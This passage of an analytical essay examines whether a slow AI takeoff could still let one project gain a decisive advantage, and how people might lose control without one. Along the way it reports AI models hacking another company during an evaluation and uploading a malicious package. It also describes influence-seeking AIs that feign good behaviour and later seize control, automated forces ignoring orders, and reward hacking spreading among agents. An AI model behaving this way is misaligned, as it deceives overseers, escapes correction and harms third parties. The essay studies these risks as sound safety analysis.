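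Another commenter questioned whether the 30-year figure applied to companies. Kokotajlo had taken it from great powers, which were already a sizeable part of the world. An AI project spending a billion dollars a year was about 1/100,000 of the world economy and would have to double about 17 times to match its size. Kokotajlo replied that Hernán Cortés had landed in Mexico with an even smaller share of the region's people and income, and ruled it three years later. But Cortés also had many thousands of local allies, so superior technology alone does not explain his victory. AI companies have grown a great deal since that exchange. Anthropic's run-rate revenue is now about $80 billion, which is still less than a thousandth of world output.

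Kokotajlo expected the objection that rivals could form a coalition and cut the leader off from their discoveries. He thought such a coalition would be hard to organize, because AI research depends on a few unusually able people talking face to face, and that if it succeeded, it would amount to a single project with a decisive advantage. Christiano disagreed in the comments, where he said he thought AI progress came mostly from computing power, energy, data and other software, and that a coalition would look much like today's world economy. The toy model also left out trade. Companies routinely pay to use each other's private technology, so a project that refused to sell anything would soon lack the money and equipment to keep up.

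A third commenter suggested that a project could do both, by selling the use of its AI while keeping the methods secret, as Google does with its search engine. The leading AI developers now do this. Their customers send requests to a model on the developer's computers without seeing how it works. Christiano was right that the leaders would sell, but they have not had to reveal their methods to do so.

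### Kokotajlo's correction

Kokotajlo himself found the most serious problem with the argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (Kokotajlo, 2021), he wrote that he had confused two ways of measuring a lead. An ideas lead is how many more discoveries the leader has than the second-placed project. A clock-time lead is how long the second-placed project would need to reach the leader's present level. If everyone's progress speeds up, the same number of secret ideas gives the leader a shorter clock-time lead. Many commenters had attacked his claim that a leader could keep its lead for several years, but as far as he could tell, none had noticed this mistake.

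To illustrate the mistake with invented numbers, suppose a leader has 30 secret ideas and its rivals gain new ideas only from what others publish. At the industrial-era pace, taken here as 10 published ideas a year, the rivals need three years to catch up. Conquest at that pace requires a 30-year lead, or 300 ideas.

| Published ideas per year | Lead from 30 secret ideas | Lead needed for conquest | Secret ideas needed for conquest |
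|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 years | 30 years | 300 |
| 100 | 0.3 years | 3 years | 300 |
| 1,000 | 11 days | 0.3 years | 300 |

The 2019 argument in effect compared the three-year lead in the top row with the three years needed in the middle row. But once the pace has risen tenfold, the leader's 30 secret ideas amount to a lead of only 0.3 years. The leader would still need ten times as many to conquer, just as it did before. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a takeoff is almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead would have been in the twentieth century.

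The original argument does work if every project keeps all its ideas secret. Suppose each project's stock of ideas doubles every year, and the leader has 200 while its rival has 100. Two years later they have 800 and 400. The rival is still exactly one year behind, but that year now amounts to a lead of 400 ideas instead of 100. Kokotajlo compared this to two identical cars accelerating onto a highway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. If the leader instead finds only 10% of its new ideas itself and takes the rest from public research, that research is like a strong wind that provides most of the acceleration and pushes both cars equally. The distance still grows slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically.

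A commenter then asked whether the power to take over would depend on the lead in ideas rather than on clock time. Kokotajlo said maybe, and called his model "a bit janky". He wanted historical data on whether the years needed for conquest had fallen as fast as the rate of discovery had risen. In the table the two measures agree, because conquest always takes 300 ideas. Measuring in ideas makes it easier to see that the leader needs to find and keep a large enough share of the world's discoveries before the takeoff ends.

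### What survives the correction

Kokotajlo still believed that faster progress shortens the lead needed for conquest, and that companies often start with leads of 0.3 to 3 years. He also thought a company that did about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. We can roughly check this with the invented numbers. Suppose the company keeps all its discoveries secret and everyone else publishes theirs. If the world makes 100 discoveries a year, the company adds 30 secrets a year and needs nine years to go from 30 secrets to 300. At 1,000 discoveries a year, it needs about 11 months. So his claim looks reasonable if progress is near the top of Christiano's range and doubtful if it is near the bottom, although a growing stock of secrets would also speed up the company's own research.

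Christiano had meanwhile agreed that a major state could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated. He doubted only that a company could do it. Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagined a company taking over the US government through lobbying and activism backed by better technology, rather than going to war with it. AIs that the company had built or bought would probably have taken over the company first.

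Capturing a state from within would avoid the objections about size and supply lines, because whoever captures a state also gets its army and factories. But it makes the warship example less relevant, because that example shows how large a lead is enough to win a battle, and nobody has a comparable estimate of the lead needed to capture a government.

Even with this correction, secrecy could become easier. Another commenter suggested that research might speed up much more than spying and leaking, which depend on people and their relationships. A leader could then accumulate secrets faster than they escaped. Kokotajlo agreed, and predicted that a decisive advantage was probably more likely this time than in earlier periods of rapid growth. He was unsure whether easier secrecy would make up for leads getting shorter in clock time. By then he was more worried about failures that have no single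 winner.

### How large are the leads in 2026?

Kokotajlo assumed that the leader would be at least 0.3 years (about 110 days) ahead. The leading developers now seem closer together than that. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis as of October 23. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot scored 55, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53.

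The best measurements of a lag in days are for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score. On December 3, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses a different index and puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

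These figures probably understate the lead. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and puts open models 4–6 months behind on those with public questions, but 8–10 months behind on those with private ones. Developers also have better models than the ones they sell. By September 23, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. Fable 5.1 had been on sale for about three weeks, and Mythos 5.2 was not yet available.

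Even a ten-month lead would equal 30 years of the Industrial Revolution only if progress were 36 times as fast as it was then. That lead would also be over open-weight models, but the leader's closest rivals are other companies with their own secrets and unreleased models.

Kokotajlo's correction implies that these gaps should shrink as research speeds up if most ideas are public. Raschka's figures don't clearly show this. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025. The gaps for three major releases in 2026 were 95, 64 and 175 days. Five models from four companies are too few to establish a trend, but the gaps are consistent with the leaders keeping many of their ideas secret.

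METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides more direct evidence of secrecy. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help competitors move faster. This supports Kokotajlo's premise that leaders will hoard, but it doesn't show what share of progress depends on what they hoard.

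### AI that speeds up its developer's research

A leader's share of progress could grow quickly if its own AI did much of its research. AP (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's central estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, and it guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic may be pulling away from the others, but METR's two explanations for the difference concern measurement. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

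*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested only one part of research, the skill of choosing experiments and drawing conclusions from them. On eight problems typical of AI research, a model or a human expert chose the experiments, and the same coding agent always ran them. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best human attempt on each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

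At that rate, a developer whose private AI was three months ahead of its rivals' could get the same experimental result on the same hardware in about half the time, and one with a six-month lead in a quarter of the time. Rivals might not be able to make up the difference with extra chips, because Jaffe and Sherburn measured experiments done one after another, each building on the last. Kokotajlo's toy model assumes this kind of feedback, in which a project with more ideas also finds new ones faster. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts AI progress, the estimated chance of a runaway acceleration driven by better research judgment alone rose from 51% to 88%, though they call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast.

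Other results from the same study make a runaway leader look less likely. Growth in the quality of the models' final solutions has not accelerated, and quality still doubles about every 14.6 months. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, which is closer to real research, the efficiency of two models fell by half or more, though the drop was not statistically significant with so few problems. They also classified 540 of the models' solutions by originality and found none with a truly new component. If AI mainly helps its developer tune and combine published methods, rivals can probably rediscover much of what the developer keeps secret. METR also thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, though with some uncertainty.

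The models Jaffe and Sherburn tested were also sold to the public. A developer that sells its best AI lets other researchers use that AI's judgment too, and keeps only the advantage of whatever it has not yet released. That advantage would grow if a leading developer stopped selling its best models and used them only for its own research, much as companies go quiet in Kokotajlo's scenario.

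## Would institutions use the time, and could control be lost without a takeover?

A government could still restrain a developer that kept its best models to itself, and a takeoff lasting several years would give it time to do so. The time helps only if governments and companies use it well. The COVID-19 pandemic gave safety researchers an early chance to see how well they do this.

### The pandemic as a rehearsal

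In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), safety researcher Victoria Krakovna argued that the pandemic offered the same advantages that people expect from a gradual takeoff, and that most institutions did not use them. Governments had experience with SARS, but its lessons did not carry over to a virus that people could pass on without symptoms. Western countries had at least a month's warning while the disease spread in China, but most did not stock up on protective equipment or expand testing. Krakovna concluded that a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one unless institutions became more competent.

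One commenter replied that most institutions had acted within about two months, from mid-January to mid-March. That was too slow for a virus, but a soft takeoff would probably allow several years. The commenter also expected the causes of misalignment to stay much the same as AI grew stronger, so people could learn from weak systems and avoid deploying a dangerous one. The commenter partly excused governments because the pandemic had brought new problems, such as broken supply chains, but conceded the point after another participant listed ways institutions had mishandled familiar problems, including the US drug regulator obstructing testing and a three-week delay before lockdowns.

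Governments may respond to AI more slowly than the two-month figure suggests, because it measures how fast they moved once an emergency had begun, and the same commenter doubted that AI would produce such a moment. Krakovna likened the response in 2020 to how governments might handle a takeoff lasting months. For a slow takeoff, she preferred to look at how well they had prepared before 2020. Experts had warned of a coronavirus outbreak for years, but most governments had not built up medical supplies. In a later review, she found some grounds for hope because governments generally reacted faster to the Omicron variant than to the original virus. Institutions may improve with practice, at least against dangers that resemble earlier ones.

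Christiano also became less hopeful because of COVID, as he wrote in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. In 2019 he had given even odds that humanity would rise to the challenge of a new problem with very large stakes. He still thought Yudkowsky greatly underestimated how strongly governments would respond to an AI developer that tried to take over the world. Governments already understand rivals for power, so this threat would be more familiar to them than a misaligned AI.

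### Would a warning bring the right response?

In *Will there be warning shots?*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2025) doubts that even a frightening incident would help much. Each failure may look only slightly worse than the last, so people get used to them. A disaster that leaves survivors would probably come from a fairly weak AI, and companies could then argue that a smarter one would not have made the mistake. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, companies might ask for permission to rush ahead with AI for pandemic defense. Researchers still dispute whether COVID came from a laboratory leak. The institute considers that possibility alone enough reason to ban the riskiest virus research, but in August 2025 such research continued largely unchecked around the world.

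AI developers are also badly placed to learn from a failure. After a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, engineers traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaky coolant line and redesigned the spacecraft. When an AI misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behavior becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong.

Others also see governments as slow, but are more hopeful that they will act after an incident. Politicians find it hard to justify costly rules against a danger that exists only in forecasts, and an incident gives them a real event to respond to. It can also provide the two things that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, once said much stronger action would need: better evidence of imminent danger and enough detail to write rules that might work.

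These views are closer than they look. The institute's own example of a strong response to a shock is the US invasion of Iraq after the September 11 attacks, though Iraq's government had little part in those attacks. Some US officials already wanted to topple that government and used the attacks as an excuse. An incident can make drastic action possible, but people who already have a plan may decide what that action is.

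### What institutions did in 2026

OpenAI disclosed an incident of roughly this kind in July 2026. Its models had hacked into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI technology, during an evaluation, according to *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026). OpenAI pledged to support a joint investigation. Breaking into another company's systems is close to the crime-sized warning that Shah gave 90% odds, although these models were under test and not yet doing much of the world's work. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) mentions another case, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the real public library of Python code.

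In November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety work. Gangwar adds that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones. But no incident prompted the delay, according to a passage of Amodei's essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

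The delay shows that a company may act on a forecast alone, but also that one company can do little to slow the arrival of dangerous capabilities. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that the delay would postpone them by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller experiments continue, and its rivals do not have to wait. The estimate does not measure what the company might learn about alignment during the six-week delay.

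Governments moved fastest on a security problem. On December 5, *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first. Three days earlier, the National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to newer standards, and Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Officials could act quickly because they already had replacement standards that these weaknesses do not affect, but they have no comparable replacement for a misaligned AI.

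The US president became more willing to discuss the danger, but not to regulate AI. In September, Donald Trump dismissed fears that AI would destroy humanity, the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). About three weeks later, he announced a task force under the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). In November, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

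Of these steps, only OpenAI's promised investigation was clearly a response to an alignment failure. That is weak support for the hope that incidents will lead to rules, though five months is a short time to write them.

### Two ways to fail without a single winner

Even institutions that respond well to incidents could miss changes that never look like incidents. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes two ways people could lose control if they fail to make AI do what they intend. Neither requires one AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

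AI might become much better at goals that people can measure quickly, such as Christiano's example of persuading Bob to vote for Alice, than at goals they can't. AI that police use to reduce reported crime might suppress complaints and hide failures. Investors might grow richer on paper while their AI advisers manipulate them into thinking they influence the world. For a while, people notice such problems and choose better measures. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for them, so they hand the job of choosing measures to AI, which also pursues something measurable. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Because people really do get richer for a time, experts disagree about whether anything is wrong, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something is.

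People may be able to improve their measures for longer than this story suggests. For instance, combining several benchmarks helped the agents that Chen and colleagues studied. But a test for "a good society" is much harder to write than one for flattery.

Christiano's other story concerns AIs that seek influence. Training favors whatever performs well, and an AI that seeks influence has a reason to perform well, because doing so gains it more influence. If people then give more responsibility to AIs that seem well behaved, they reward the appearance of good behavior. These AIs are useful at first. If people promptly correct every small failure, they may never see a medium-sized one.

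Later in Christiano's scenario, society depends on so many automated systems that it could not recover if they failed together. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack makes a few of them fail, and the disruption pushes others into conditions they weren't trained for. Influence-seeking AIs now gain more by taking control than by cooperating, and once they do, people can't get rid of them. Christiano also imagines a quieter version, in which military leaders give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it.

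He himself gives one reason for doubt, which is that training changes an AI gradually, so it might acquire roughly the right aims before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. But if those aims are still imperfect at that point, further training could just as easily strengthen its wish for influence. One participant in a later debate was more hopeful, and put the chance that AIs will not scheme until somewhat after they surpass top human experts at nearly everything at about 60%. The same person guessed there was about a 35% chance that this would happen and that people would also manage to hand alignment research over to such AIs safely.

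Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (2026) gives some evidence that failures can be linked. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after they saw a teammate get away with it, and rejecting the teammate's cheat gave little protection. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Testing AIs one at a time could therefore miss failures that appear when they work together. But cheating on a task is very different from seeking power, and the experiments did not test whether many systems would fail at once in a crisis.

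### Gradual disempowerment

People might lose control even if no AI sought influence. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well largely because they need people to function. If AI takes over the work, people lose much of their influence, even if each AI follows its instructions.

In the United States, pay for labor is about 60% of economic output, and consumer spending is about 70%. Businesses therefore need people as workers and as customers. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, most people lose their wages and much of their say over what the economy produces. A company that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to one that doesn't. People also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes them easier to replace. Output might grow quickly throughout, so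 it would be a poor warning sign, as Kokotajlo expected it to be for a takeover. In the worst case, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many people can't afford necessities.

Culture has also depended on people. Beliefs that badly harmed a community tended to disappear when that community lost out to others. Once AIs can create and spread ideas among themselves, an idea can flourish no matter how much it harms people. AIs could also test new versions of propaganda or addictive entertainment faster than people learn to resist them.

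States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and some of these people can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare future states to countries that live on oil revenue, where governments depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. Taxes on AI companies could put every government in that position, and automated police could stop protests before they began.

Each change makes the others harder to reverse. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, which helps them replace more workers. Some remedies also create problems elsewhere. If the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy things, but they now rely on a state that no longer needs them. If the government protects people from manipulative AI content, it gains more power over what they see.

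The economic step is the easiest to attack. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson points out that people will still own capital when they no longer earn wages. Unless AIs own property, all income will go to human owners. If AIs do earn wages, competition from new copies may push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments can tax whatever is left. People would still have most of the money and could refuse to buy culture that harms them. Davidson accepts that a small group might end up with nearly all the wealth and power. He guesses that if people solve alignment, disempowerment of everyone would be about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

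In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios leave out conflict. In them, every change reinforces the next, and society slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People have organized against technologies before and changed their course. This is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline, but resistance may fail. Christiano expected popular movements for reform but thought they would be badly directed, and Kulveit and colleagues explain how automated police might defeat them.

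### Could AI advisers help people correct the drift?

Davidson's main hope is that people will see the danger coming. If alignment works, presidents and chief executives can ask truthful, superintelligent AI advisers where their policies lead. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, so perhaps a few dozen people would have to cooperate. They would deal with one another repeatedly, which makes agreements easier to keep. Because this danger grows slowly, he would postpone most work on it until people understand it better and have powerful AI to help.

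A defender of the gradual disempowerment argument replied that leaders have less freedom than this suggests, because they mostly serve the institutions they head and may lose their positions if they put human influence ahead of competitive success. The defender imagined an adviser that correctly warns a user that only massive reform of the government can prevent disempowerment, then refuses to help because the reform would be illegal. According to Wilbin's summary of an interview, David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, similarly argued that competition can cause a race to the bottom even if your personal AI is perfectly aligned with you.

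Advice can also change the person who takes it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) considers an AI that can only talk. Its user can ignore any one answer. Over a long relationship, though, the user may follow more of its advice and come to want different things, without feeling either change as a loss. How much this matters depends on whether the AI is benevolent, so AI advisers can't make up for poor alignment.

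Davidson also tried to make the best case against his own view. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs, all of which gain by using slightly misaligned AI. In this scenario, people adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing, and most ignore truthful advisers in favor of ones that play down the risks. He found this case more convincing than he had expected, but he doubted that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long, because millions of AIs would be working on alignment, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a person.

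So truthful advisers would probably let people notice the drift if they wanted to know about it, but correcting it would still require competitors to agree in time. People often delegate decisions and keep the power to change the goals and rules, so delegation alone need not mean losing control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only when people have lost both their influence and any realistic means of restoring it. In a 2021 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Christiano described how that could happen. Once people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI employees, those AIs could stop any attempt to reverse the change, and people would have nobody else to do the work. Davidson's suggestion to wait for a clearer view of the problem is therefore safe only if people can still act by then.

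### Would a kind, smooth takeoff be enough?

In *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, Raymond Arnold makes a bleaker forecast, despite more optimistic assumptions. He supposes that superintelligent AIs are somewhat nice, experiments on weaker systems are informative, defensive systems stop any AI that tries to improve itself explosively, and early agreements protect Earth. He also supposes that nobody manages a global halt or fully solves alignment, and that no single authority governs the solar system. He guesses that most biological humans would then die, or die out, within about 10 to 80 years. He thinks the assumptions are too optimistic and 80 years very unrealistic.

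His argument relies on natural selection. Digital minds are easy to copy and modify, and some will try to take as many resources as they can. At first there is plenty for everyone. Once AIs have claimed the solar system, the greedier lineages have more resources and more descendants, so even if the first AIs are kind, later generations become less willing to leave anything for people. AIs may think and act hundreds or thousands of times faster than people, so a few decades could bring thousands of years' worth of change. Arnold compares humanity's position to that of peoples whose land industrial empires wanted.

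Superintelligent AIs might foresee this and agree to prevent it. Arnold accepts that such an agreement would solve the problem, but only if the AIs that care about people make it while they are still dominant. Even a year's delay might be too long. One commenter doubted that anyone could plan so far ahead, comparing it to foreseeing everything that would follow from the steam engines of 1712. The commenter preferred to muddle through, because trying to control the whole future might make the problem harder, but would not say that muddling through was likely to end well. The objection is therefore more to Arnold's remedy than to his forecast.

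The timing is easier to question. Arnold expects defenses to fail eventually against whoever first takes the resources of other stars and galaxies. But the nearest star beyond the sun is over four light-years away and the nearest large galaxy about 2.5 million, so distant resources could play little part in a conflict within 80 years. His estimate therefore depends on how soon AIs use up the solar system, and on whether the defenses he assumes at the start can keep improving until then.
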